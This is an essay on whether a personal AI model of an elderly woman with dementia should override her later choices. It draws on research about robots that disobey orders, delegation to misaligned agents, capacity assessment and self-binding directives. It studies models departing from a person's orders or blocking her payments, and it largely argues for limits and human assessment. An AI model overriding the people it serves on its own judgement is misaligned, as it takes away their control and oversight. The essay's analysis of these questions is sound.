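A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot starts with a range of guesses about the person's weights, updates them after every order, and takes the action that is best by its average estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage is never negative, and that it always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. It can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Suppose Ruth at 70 had ordered fish every Friday for a year and then, while distracted, asked for the liver she always sent back. An obedient kitchen would have sent her the liver, but the best possible robot would probably have sent fish.

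The less reliable the person is, the greater the robot's eventual advantage, because there are more mistakes to correct. But her orders also reveal less about what she wants, so the robot learns more slowly. Simulations with ten actions and ten features showed both effects. A personal model seems to avoid this trade-off, because it learns from a person while her $\beta$ is low and is used after her $\beta$ has risen. If Ruth's $\beta$ has risen and nothing else about her has changed, this is a strong argument for trusting the model.

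The same mathematics gives her request some weight. If she is 60% reliable, a single request for antibiotics multiplies the odds in favour of treatment by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An 80% reliable prediction of refusal multiplies the odds in favour of refusal by 4, so it outweighs up to three independent requests. Four would outweigh the prediction, since 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.1.

But Ruth's requests probably aren't independent. The rule treats each mistake as a separate accident, like pressing the wrong button. If that were why her reliability was 0.6, she would keep changing her answer, and would give the same one ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. If Ruth asks for the medicine on ten different days, either she really wants it or something is causing the same mistake each time, such as a belief that she has only a cold. Raising $\beta$ doesn't represent either possibility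 well.

The rule also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, because $d$ is larger. Dementia can have the opposite effect. Ruth may choose her lunch well but be unable to follow a doctor's explanation of a serious operation, because it requires her to hold too many things in mind. Assessors judge capacity separately for each decision, and a delegate would need to estimate $\beta$ the same way.

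### Fixed values and missing features

The proof that inferring preferences beats obedience assumes that $\theta$ never changes, whereas the framework of Carroll and colleagues allows a person's values to shift. After Ruth's conversion at 74, a robot with this assumption would at first treat orders that didn't fit its estimate of her weights as errors. As these orders accumulated, it would revise its estimate, but it would combine evidence from before and after the conversion, and might end up serving an average of her old and new values that matched neither. When Ruth was 78, it would similarly treat a lost value, a revised value and a slip of the tongue as the same kind of noise.

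Milli and colleagues test another assumption, that the robot knows which features matter to the person. When they gave it irrelevant extra features, it still did better than an obedient robot. When they removed features the person cared about, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

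One of their proofs helps explain why a missing feature does so much damage. Suppose Ruth's model describes three rooms in a nursing home only by quiet and view, and the middle room is exactly halfway between the other two on both. Whatever weights the model gives to quiet and view, it can never rank the middle room above both others. If Ruth asks for the middle room because her friend lives next door, the model will treat her request as a mistake however often she repeats it, and it can't learn that she values company.

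Ruth's real model could easily have gaps like this. Her interviewers asked about treatment, independence and intellectual life. If nobody asked how she would feel about an afternoon with the radio on, the model will classify her pleasure in such afternoons as an error of judgement.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether the orders fit any weights it can represent. If too many don't, it assumes that it is missing a feature and goes on obeying. In simulations with ten initial orders, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Ruth's developers could have run a similar check when she was 70, because a choice that the model couldn't fit then was probably not a mistake. The check would be much less informative at 78, when such a choice might be due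 to a missing feature or to her illness. A check at 70 also can't find features that only began to matter later.

A robot can also be wrong about $\beta$. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that uses only the weights that best fit the orders acts the same even if it has the wrong value for $\beta$, but their proof assumes that one value applies to the whole history. If $\beta$ has risen without the robot knowing, it gives Ruth's recent orders as much weight as her old ones, and if it wrongly assumes that her judgement has declined, it gives her orders too little weight. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

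### Trusting a delegate with every decision

The robot in these examples decides when to override the person, but philosophers have also asked when she should choose to hand over her decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) compares deferring to an expert with giving someone power of attorney. On this account, you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have it made using the expert's opinions than your own. The decision would still be made to serve your aims.

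They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. Let $X$ be any uncertain quantity, such as how many more good years Ruth will have. Let $\mathbb{E}(X)$ be the expert's estimate of it, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be the principal's own estimate. The principal totally trusts the expert if, for every such quantity and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t$$

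If she learns that the expert's estimate is at least three good years, her own estimate becomes at least three as well, though she doesn't have to match the expert's figure exactly.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose Ruth at 70 thinks the expert is too optimistic, and would expect only two good years if she learned that its estimate was at least three. She has to choose between a treatment with an uncertain outcome and one that guarantees two and a half good years. The expert would pick the uncertain treatment whenever it estimated three years or more. Ruth would expect to lose half a year each time, so there is at least one decision she wouldn't hand over, and total trust rules out every such case.

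The condition is demanding, but it doesn't require the expert to be certain. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely possibilities. If the first is true, the expert is 80% confident of it. If the second is true, the expert is 90% confident of it. The principal can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she bets on her own, her expected gain is zero. If the expert bets for her, she wins every time, because it is always more confident of the true possibility.

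Herrmann and colleagues then drop the assumption that the delegate shares the principal's aims. They prove that for her to prefer handing over every decision in a rich range of possible ones, the two must be almost perfectly aligned. If she learned exactly what the delegate believes and wants, she would have to find that whenever she prefers one option to another, so does the delegate. If they ranked even one pair of options differently, she might face a choice between those two, and the delegate would choose the one she liked less.

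The theorem also assumes that both the principal and the delegate maximise expected utility, meaning they have consistent preferences and always choose the option with the best average outcome. Herrmann and colleagues admit that neither people nor language models reliably do this. They treat the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of delegation, which should be even harder when nobody can see what a system is trying to achieve.

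The result is compatible with general powers of attorney, even though no daughter agrees with her mother about everything. A mother who signs one may expect only that her affairs will go better on the whole, not that her daughter will do at least as well as she would on every conceivable decision. Likewise, the theorem leaves open whether Ruth could rationally hand over everything to an imperfect model. It only rules out doing so on the ground that the model would never choose worse than she would.

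### Trusting a delegate in one domain

Herrmann and colleagues argue that a misaligned delegate can be worth trusting with a particular kind of decision if it knows enough. They illustrate the trade-off with a woman who must decide whether to open a box. It contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and if she leaves it closed she gets nothing. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it.

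She could let an adviser decide for her. He first learns one of the two values that are not in the box, but his preferences differ from hers. Half the time he values every outcome 4 points higher than she does, and half the time 3 points lower. In the first case, he opens the box whatever he has learned, so his information doesn't help her and she still averages 2. In the second, he opens it only if he knows that the −5 isn't there, so she avoids every loss but misses half the gains, and averages about 1.83.

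Averaged over the 12 equally likely cases listed in the paper, delegating earns her 23/12, or about 1.92, while deciding for herself earns 2, so she should keep the decision, though by a small margin. The paper reaches the same conclusion by a much wider margin. Its score, on which lower is better, is −0.917 for delegating and −2 for deciding alone. The −0.917 doesn't follow from the listed cases, because the sum omits two gains, a 3 and an 8. The conference version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), also prints −0.917.

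In the recomputed payoffs, an adviser with his information who wanted exactly what she wanted would earn her 28/12, or about 2.33. His information is therefore worth a third of a point to her, but his misalignment lowers her payoff by slightly more than that.

A variation that isn't in the paper shows why the kind of decision matters. Suppose the worst value in the box is −20 instead of −5. The average is now negative, so on her own she never opens the box and gets nothing. The adviser, whose biases haven't changed, opens it only when he knows the −20 isn't there, and she earns about 1.83. She should now delegate to him, because the −20 is bad enough to outweigh his biases.

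The same could be true of a personal model. If Ruth's model were slightly too thrifty, it might misjudge which birthday presents she would like to give but still judge well whether a caller who wants her bank details is a fraud. The model's developers would need to measure its accuracy separately in each domain, because a doctor could learn little from tests on resuscitation about how it would handle her money, or even her antibiotics.

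Delegates can also differ in the options available to them, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, a woman can open three boxes and her adviser can open the same three and two better ones. They have the same information and aims. Her average payoff is about 0.67 per box if she chooses and 1.9 if he does, so she would gain even if he charged her a fee of 1 each time. Ruth's model might similarly be able to watch her accounts all night or compare every care home in the county. But a delegate with greater reach can also do harm. If it has access to all her accounts, it can empty them, and if it talks to her daily, it can change what she wants.

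You can trust a delegate in one domain without letting its opinions replace everyone else's. *local trust*, a LessWrong post about the work by Dorst and colleagues, describes a weather forecaster who is somewhat overconfident. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, you should believe 70%. Letting her decide whether you take an umbrella is still better than deciding without a forecast, but hearing her forecast and adjusting it yourself is better still. By the same reasoning, if the model is better than Ruth's daughter at predicting Ruth's wishes about treatment, the daughter would be wrong to ignore it, but she needn't obey it. She might know that Ruth was always gloomier in interviews than at home, and so lower its estimate of the chance that Ruth would refuse.

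Ruth could also have found out by trial which decisions to hand over. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could repeatedly choose whether to delegate, see the results and adjust. At 70, Ruth could have let the model order her groceries for a month, then manage her diary, and taken either job back if she disliked the results. They note that this works less well as the stakes rise. Ruth could not safely test whether the model should refuse antibiotics for her, because a mistake could kill her, and its success with groceries would be weak evidence of how well it would make life-and-death decisions.

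### Whose assessment counts

In Dorst's theorem, the principal assesses the delegate by her own beliefs, and in Herrmann's, by her own beliefs and values. That works for Ruth at 70, but at 78 her judgement is in doubt. If asked whether to hand this decision to the model, she would presumably say no, because it would refuse the medicine she wants. If her doctor follows her answer, he relies on judgement that may be unsound, but if he dismisses it as unsound, he assumes what he was trying to find out.

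The model can't judge Ruth's reliability by itself. If it estimated her $\beta$ from how often she departed from its predictions, each disagreement would make her look less reliable, and the model would give less weight to her next one. Her earlier self or a third party has to judge her reliability on other evidence.

At 70, Ruth could have put hard cases to the model, corrected its mistakes and said which decisions she would trust it with, but she couldn't have measured how reliable her own judgement would be at 78. Dorst and colleagues include rational, better-informed future selves among the experts most philosophers think people should defer to. Ruth at 78 is better informed about what it is like to live with dementia, but worse at following medical explanations. At 70, she could therefore reasonably have trusted her later self about whether her days were worth having, but not about the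 risks of an operation. This domain-specific trust would give her request for antibiotics more weight than a general reliability of 0.6 suggests.

A doctor can't directly measure $q$, how often Ruth's choices at 78 match her considered values. To estimate it, he needs cases where he already knows what those values imply. Her disagreements with the model, or with her own answers at 70, don't give him such cases, because she may have changed her mind. He can more easily test whether she understands what he tells her, and then estimate from that how far to rely on her choices.

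Whoever makes the assessment also has to decide how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If a prediction has a 73% chance of being right, following it makes sense unless wrongly following it would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Ruth at 70, Ruth at 78, her daughter and her doctor could accept the same probability and still disagree about the antibiotics, because each would choose a different ratio.

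## How much decline is enough, and who decides

Comparing Ruth's reliability with the model's only makes sense once she has lost the final say. So somebody must first judge whether she has capacity, and there is no standard procedure for this. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, note that the treating doctor makes this judgement, and that doctors can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

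### Interviews and verdicts

Some clinicians use a structured interview. The best known is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The interviewer tells the patient about her illness, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, then asks questions that test each of the four abilities. An answer earns 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. The maximum score is 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

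*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that the manual sets no pass mark. Two doctors could both give Ruth 3 out of 6 for understanding and disagree about whether 3 is enough, so good agreement on scores is only mildly reassuring. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) found almost perfect agreement between raters, but the agreement was on scores, and the 39 patients were psychiatric inpatients.

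Interviewers also have to choose which facts to ask about. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) asked 25 experts which facts about two new Alzheimer's drugs a patient most needs to understand. In the first round, no single risk of lecanemab, one of the two drugs, got votes from half of them. After seeing the group's choices, 21 of the experts voted again and settled on a short list, with at least 80% agreement on each item. Without such a list, a patient might pass one doctor's interview and fail another's because the doctors asked about different side effects. Only 4% of psychiatrists in a survey the paper cites used the MacCAT-T in practice, possibly because tailoring the questions takes effort. The interview itself takes just 20 to 25 minutes.

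Most assessors rely on their own clinical judgement, and they often disagree about people with mild dementia. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors watched videotaped interviews and judged whether each person could consent to treatment. They agreed 98% of the time about healthy older people but only 56% of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, where chance alone would have produced about 50%.

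Neurologists have similar trouble judging how severe dementia is, which is a different question from capacity but bears on it. *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey* reports how well 27 neurologists agreed after reading the same 30 medical histories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for severe dementia but only 0.34 for mild dementia.

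Ordinary clinicians can also miss incapacity that a specialist finds. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 people admitted to a Swiss medical ward. Of these, 38 plainly couldn't consent because they were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A senior psychiatrist judged that 14 of the other 157 couldn't either. Experienced clinicians on the ward identified 8 of those 14 (57.1%) and, judging by their other errors, wrongly classed 5 of the remaining 143 as incapable. A short questionnaire did worse on both counts. These comparisons treat the psychiatrist's judgement as correct, but another psychiatrist might have picked a slightly different 14.

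A diagnosis may also sway assessors. According to Karneboge and colleagues, they tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that may precede dementia. Up to 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment lack capacity. Ruth, at 76, might therefore have lost control of a decision on the day she was diagnosed, even though her abilities had not changed.

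### Good mornings and hard decisions

Even a perfect assessor would get different results from Ruth at different times. On a good morning she can explain her gift to her new friend, and by the evening she can't. Which result should count depends partly on the decision. A gift happens once, so it may be enough that she understands it when she makes it, especially if she wants the same thing on several good mornings and somebody keeps a record. Managing an investment account is ongoing, and she could lose the money on a bad afternoon.

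The decision about the gift is also harder than it looks, because it involves arithmetic. Suppose Ruth has £200,000, wants to give away £150,000, and may soon need care that costs £5,000 a month. She could pay for 40 months of care if she keeps the money, but only ten if she makes the gift. Toomey (2021), in *How to End Our Stories*, notes that Alzheimer's disease often impairs judgement and abstract thought early, and increasingly affects arithmetic, while social skills can last for years. Ruth might chat so well with a bank clerk that he never suspects she can't do this sum. An assessor should ask her about the sum and the friend separately, since she may be clear about the friend even if she can't do the sum.

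She should have help before anyone tests her. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* lists measures that research suggests are useful: fewer options, short sentences, more time and reminders of what has been said. Pictures are less certain to help. When Vossberg and colleagues interviewed 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease, they showed half of them a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effects and the drug's actual box, and found no significant improvement. The patients had little room to improve, since they already averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding, against 5.50 for 30 healthy people, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the other three abilities.

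### Should riskier choices demand more capacity?

If abilities come in degrees, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Buchanan and Brock defended what is often called a sliding scale, on which riskier decisions require more ability. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs less ability than one deciding whether to withdraw life support. An English court took the same view in a case about refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

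The usual argument weighs two mistakes. An assessor can let someone without capacity harm herself, or can overrule someone who has it. As the possible harm grows, the first mistake gets worse relative to the second, so it makes sense to demand more ability. Clinicians do reason this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing, whom one assessor found unable to decide what to eat. A therapist then established that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity after all. (The second verdict came from a different assessor, so the lower risk may not explain all of the change.)

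Critics reply that this lets assessors overrule choices they dislike. The philosopher Mark Wicclair argued that doctors' promise never to override a competent patient for her own good is empty if they can raise the standard for competence whenever they think her choice is bad enough. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found this objection in 8 of the 41 publications it reviewed, though 22 supported the sliding scale.

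Brock answered that the promise would be empty only if an assessor could find a patient incapable merely by disapproving of the patient's choice. But the assessor must also identify some weakness in how the patient understands or reasons. This requirement protects a healthy Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, because there is no such weakness. It protects Ruth much less, because her mild or moderate dementia will always give a disapproving assessor a weakness to identify.

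A more cautious version keeps the level a person must meet fixed but requires stronger evidence when more is at stake. Twelve of the publications accept only this version, and Berens and Kim found no critic who attacked it. For the gift, it would mean adding a second interview or a second assessor rather than raising the score needed. It is the better rule for someone like Ruth, though some writers doubt that the two versions differ much in practice.

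The sliding scale also seems to imply that a patient can have the capacity to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept this. Others say that a risky refusal only gives doctors a reason to assess the patient's capacity more closely, and that their finding applies to both consent and refusal.

In the case of Ruth's pneumonia, the assessor also has to decide which choice is risky. Accepting antibiotics is safe by ordinary medical standards, so the standard of competence is low. Ruth may well meet it, in which case the model's prediction no longer matters. But by the values Ruth held at 70, accepting them risks years of a life she dreaded, so the standard is high and she fails to meet it. The assessor therefore can't set the standard without first deciding whose values count. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, which defends the sliding scale, treats how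 to determine risk as central to whether the view is plausible.

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would replace the threshold with an open weighing of the harm, the person's own values, her abilities and the wrong of overruling her. This is more honest, but it means that no level of competence guarantees her the right to decide regardless of what others think. It would at least prevent double counting, as when a doctor demands more competence of Ruth because the gift could ruin her, and then cites the same danger as a reason to follow the model.

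### A widening gap between the person and her model

A personal model seems to give an earlier warning of decline than any interview. A company could compare Ruth's decisions with the model's predictions every month and report when the gap grew. This would measure her against her own past, which is useful because a retired judge could lose a good deal of ability and still do well on a test designed for everyone.

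Toomey describes a similar theory, Essentialism, on which a decision should stand if it fits the values and traits that define the person, and a departure from them may justify stepping in. A second paper, *As Long As I'm Me* (Toomey 2021), argues that decisions about property should depend on whether the owner is still the same person, not on how well she now thinks. In one example, an old man leaves his house to a friend, and a voice assistant becomes conscious when the man dies. The assistant is now a person, but that doesn't make it the owner of the house. Likewise, if dementia had replaced Ruth with somebody else, that new person would have no right to give away Ruth's savings.

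But the gap doesn't measure identity. Ruth's conversion at 74 would have widened it sharply, but she was plainly the same woman. Older people seem to want a different test. Toomey surveyed 235 American seniors and interviewed 25, and concluded that nearly all of them wanted to lose control only when they were no longer the same person, which they understood as a break in their life story. A conversion can be part of that story. The sample was small and this is Toomey's interpretation, but it gives little support to using departures from a prediction as the test.

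Treating the gap between Ruth's choice and the model's prediction as proof of incapacity would also be circular. Her choice would count only when it matched the prediction, so it could never change the outcome. The rule would appear to make no mistakes, because everyone it flagged would be defined as lacking capacity. To find its real error rate, someone would have to assess the same people's capacity in another way.

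Suppose 100 of 1,000 users lack capacity for the decision in question, and the flag correctly identifies 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly rules out 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack capacity | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Have capacity | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged users, or 47%, lack capacity. In a healthier group, where 1% of users lack capacity, only about 7% of those flagged would lack it. Frequent checks increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If each monthly check wrongly flagged 10% of capable users, independently of the last, 72% of them would get at least one false alarm within a year.

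Since a flagged user is more likely than not to have capacity, a flag should lead only to steps that would be reasonable with any competent adult. Someone could tell Ruth about the flag, ask how she is, and suggest that a doctor check for an infection or a new drug that might be confusing her. They could offer a capacity assessment if there were other grounds for doubt. Nobody should freeze her account or expect her to prove she is well.

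An independent assessment of each flagged person would remove most of the false flags. If assessors were as accurate as the clinicians in Fassassi and colleagues' study, they would confirm about 46 of the 80 true flags and only 3 of the 90 false ones, so 94% of confirmed cases would be correct. The two steps together would still miss 54 of the 100 people who lacked capacity. If the assessors knew about the flag, it might influence them, and the 94% would be too high.

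Some of the people missed would still be choosing as they always did. Suppose Ruth sends a large cheque to her old law school, which she has supported for decades. The model predicts the gift and so doesn't flag it, but she has forgotten that she sent the same cheque last week. Signs of how she is thinking would be more useful here than what she decides. In Vossberg and colleagues' patients, the number of animals a person could name in a minute correlated strongly with understanding (0.61). A program could watch for repeated payments or a shrinking vocabulary without judging her values, though either sign would only be a reason to look further.

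### Who should certify the loss of capacity

If the model certified Ruth's incapacity, a single error could make it wrong about both her wishes and her capacity. For example, if its data contained nothing about how much she has come to value company, it would wrongly predict that she wouldn't make the gift, and then count her wish to make it as a symptom. Its developer may also earn more when the model takes over her affairs, or may want the model's predictions to prevail.

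People can also have a stake in the finding. Ruth's daughter expects to inherit the savings, so she gains if an assessor finds that her mother can't give them away. The friend gains if the assessor finds that Ruth can. Both may be honest, and they know things an assessor needs to hear, such as whether Ruth has been paying bills twice. But neither should choose the assessor or make the finding.

That leaves a trained clinician who has no stake in the result. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* (Poppe, Elger and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors often have too little training. The clinician should interview Ruth and write down a provisional view before seeing the model's prediction. The old interviews could then help, for instance by showing that an odd-sounding reason is one she has given all her life. Ruth should be able to ask for a second opinion, and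 for a new assessment if she improves.

### Helping her decide for herself

Before anyone takes the decision away from Ruth, she could have help making it. In supported decision-making, a person chooses people she trusts to explain things, take notes and remind her what she has heard, but she still makes the decision herself. Ruth might ask a former colleague to go through the care costs with her and go with her to the bank. They could write down which decisions he helps with and how, and change the arrangement as her needs change.

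It is not always clear when helping someone decide becomes deciding for them. In *A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of people with dementia and their families, some participants found it hard to tell the two apart. A supporter whose only duty was to follow Ruth's preferences could talk her into new ones and then follow those.

One answer is to focus the support on Ruth's values. UC Riverside's *Supported Decision-Making for People with Dementia Should Focus on Their Values* gives the example of someone who wants to make a large, unnecessary purchase. A supporter might remind him that he has been saving for his grandchildren, and step in more forcefully only if his choice would harm what he cares about. This gives a standard for judging the supporter as well as the choice. The colleague who reminds Ruth of her daughter is helping her, but the friend is exploiting her if he persuades her to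 forget her daughter.

This works only if the value is still hers, so a supporter has to ask her about it first.

### Four roles for the model in Ruth's gift

The model's least intrusive option is to remind Ruth of her earlier values. Suppose she said at 70 that she never wanted her daughter to pay for her care. Her colleague could find the passage, read it to her and ask whether she still feels that way. She might then decide to give £10,000, or say that her daughter is rich and the friend isn't. This requires no finding of incapacity, since friends remind one another of such things all the time. But a program that brought the passage up every evening would be pressuring her and would wear her down.

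The model could also advise a surrogate, but it should do so only after an independent assessor has found that Ruth can't decide about the gift. The surrogate should see the evidence behind the model's prediction. Even if the model predicts that Ruth would have thought it reckless to give away most of her savings, she might still have given some.

A third role is to delay an irreversible act. A bank could hold any transfer above a certain size for two weeks while somebody talks to Ruth. This would be fairest if she had agreed to it while well, and if the size of the payment, not her disagreement with the model, triggered the delay. The hold should end automatically unless an assessor finds that she lacks capacity. Without that limit, a series of short delays could become a refusal. Delay suits the gift because the money will still be there in two weeks, but putting off antibiotics for the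 pneumonia would amount to withholding them.

The model's last possible role is to decide whether the transfer goes ahead. To block it alone, the model would need accuracy that nobody has shown for gifts of this kind, and no one would be there to notice what its data had left out. Even if Ruth is found to lack capacity, a surrogate can allow a smaller gift, which a model limited to yes or no can't do. He might learn from the old interviews that Ruth often helped friends with their rent, keep most of the savings for her care, and let her give her friend a cheque for £2,000.

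## Authorising a model in advance, and the law on conflicting wishes

Besides agreeing to let her bank delay large gifts, Ruth at 70 could have signed instructions for her doctors to follow the model's predictions in later life, even if she objected by then. Some psychiatric patients already sign instructions to overrule their later wishes. These are called self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

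### Instructions to overrule oneself

In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen (2015) describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When he is manic he lets strangers into his flat, and during one episode they took everything, including his bed. Doctors usually think he is not ill enough for compulsory treatment until the damage is done. When he is well, he asks them to detain and treat him as soon as an episode begins, although he hates being detained. The warning signs he has listed include fast talking, irritability, "bible-bashing", travelling and discussing philosophical questions.

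The Netherlands has had a law for such requests since 2008 and replaced the original in 2020. The text from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publisher, requires the patient and the responsible clinician to write the directive together. They state when compulsory care should start, what it may include, how long it may last, when it must end, how long the directive is valid and which relatives to contact. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that the patient can reasonably judge their own interests. The patient, the clinician and the hospital's medical director then sign the directive.

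The signs that trigger a directive can be ordinary. Gergel and Owen cite a Dutch woman whose directive allowed six weeks of compulsory treatment if she showed two of eight signs, including unusual spending, neglecting herself, and inviting people to dinner and buying presents. A judge must also authorise the treatment after an independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case, as Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that authorisation can take more than four weeks. Manic patients often regain capacity in about a month, so authorisation may come after they no longer need it.

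Gergel and Owen propose a different trigger. If P showed his warning signs, his doctors would offer him the agreed treatment. If he refused it, they would assess his capacity at once, using his own list, and could treat him by force only if he lacked capacity. He could revoke the directive whenever he had capacity. Under the Dutch rules, he would have to repeat the procedure for making the directive in order to revoke it, including getting the independent certificate, which he could hardly do while manic.

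### Whether the directive coerces the later self

The argument for self-binding is that P knows what mania does to him and is the best judge of which harms he most wants to avoid. Leaving him free during an episode puts the choices he makes while ill above the ones he makes while well. Early treatment may also be shorter. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed people with experience of Dutch directives, and a psychologist told them that waiting for medication could double one patient's stay in hospital.

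Critics object that the directive lets an earlier self coerce a later one who may still be capable of deciding. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Doctors would then be overruling a valid refusal, and P's agreement last year wouldn't obviously justify that, because people can normally withdraw consent to treatment.

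Gergel and Owen avoid this by requiring a loss of capacity, but P may then be refused the admission he wants. He asks to be admitted "even if I seem to still have some control", because a hospital bed may no longer be available by the time he has plainly lost control. Gergel and Owen hope his list will help assessors recognise incapacity sooner. They cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted with mania had impaired capacity, but hospitals admit people who are already ill, so the figure is weak evidence about the first few days of an episode.

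A list of signs can also be circular. If Ruth at 70 had written that asking for life-prolonging treatment would show she was no longer herself, her later request for antibiotics would have triggered the document meant to overrule that request. Signs such as sleeplessness or fast speech are safer, because doctors can observe them without knowing what the patient wants.

Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of self-binding. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 77% thought it was a good idea for someone to be able to insist that others respect her advance care plan even if she disagreed with it during an episode, 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

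The researchers also analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half had practical worries. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% against 25%), so their support didn't simply reflect inexperience of detention.

Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, a figure that includes carers, and people who disliked the idea of advance planning may have ignored the email. The question also didn't mention detention or forced treatment, so some supporters may have had something milder in mind. But a directive binds only those who choose to sign one, and the survey shows that some people want to.

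Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people, seven of whom had made a directive. These seven valued the control it gave them, and worried more about whether staff would find and follow it than about coercion. The researchers found them through their clinicians, so the sample probably missed people who regretted signing.

### Why recovery matters

P has been manic many times and has recovered each time. Before he signs the directive, he can compare what he wanted while ill with what he wants when well. After an episode, he can say whether his doctors were right to detain him, and change the directive before the next one. His approval isn't perfect evidence that they were right, since a patient who depends on his doctors may tell them what they hope to hear. But he can complain, and his doctors have to see him in person.

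At 70, Ruth has never had dementia. If her doctor withholds antibiotics when she is 78, she may die, and if he gives them, she still won't recover from the dementia, so she can never tell him whether he was right. Her directive would be used only once, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Gergel and Owen say that worries about a permanent change in the person, which are prominent in debates about irreversible illness, have little bearing on bipolar disorder because the change is temporary. Their case for self-binding therefore doesn't extend to most decisions in dementia.

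The two directives also serve opposite purposes. P uses his to request treatment that he will later refuse, and if following it is a mistake, he loses some weeks of freedom. Ruth would use hers to refuse treatment that she later requests, and if following it were a mistake, she would die. German law lets people revoke an advance refusal without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because a refusal can be very dangerous, while letting someone drop it and accept care carries relatively little risk.

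The analogy works better when Ruth's confusion is temporary. Suppose an infection makes her delirious at 72, and she pulls out her drip and demands to go home. A week later she has recovered and can say whether she is glad the nurses stopped her. If she had signed an instruction to keep her in hospital during delirium, she would be in nearly the same position as P.

*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that one Dutch act now governs compulsory care for mental disorders and another covers intellectual disability and conditions such as dementia. The provisions for self-binding directives are in the act on mental disorders.

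### What consent to a personal model would have to cover

The Dutch form is still a useful template for Ruth because it makes a patient answer questions that a general statement of trust would leave open.

| Dutch self-binding directive | Consent to a personal model |
|---|---|
| When compulsory care starts | Which decisions the model may influence, and who must first find that Ruth lacks capacity |
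| What care it allows, and for how long | Whether the model may advise, delay a payment or decide |
| When the care must end | Who may switch the model off, and on what grounds |
| How long the directive is valid | The training date, and when the consent lapses unless she renews it |
| Which relatives to contact | Who may see the predictions and the passages behind them |

Ruth might trust the model to recognise fraud but not to judge whether she should live, so she would have to consent separately to its use in decisions about money, medical treatment and where she lives. She would also have to decide how her consent depends on the training date. If she hadn't renewed it since she was 70, her conversion at 74 would be a good reason to treat it as lapsed. Her consent should also specify the version of the model, because a company may replace the general model on which hers is built. General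 models differ in their usual advice about treatment, so the same interviews could then produce different predictions.

While Ruth has capacity, she should be able to switch the model off for any reason. After she loses capacity, somebody else needs that power, but her daughter stands to inherit and the developer has a commercial interest in the model. One solution is to let any of several people, including Ruth, suspend the model, but let only an independent person restart it. Suspending it does little harm if it only advises, because the doctor can still read the interviews.

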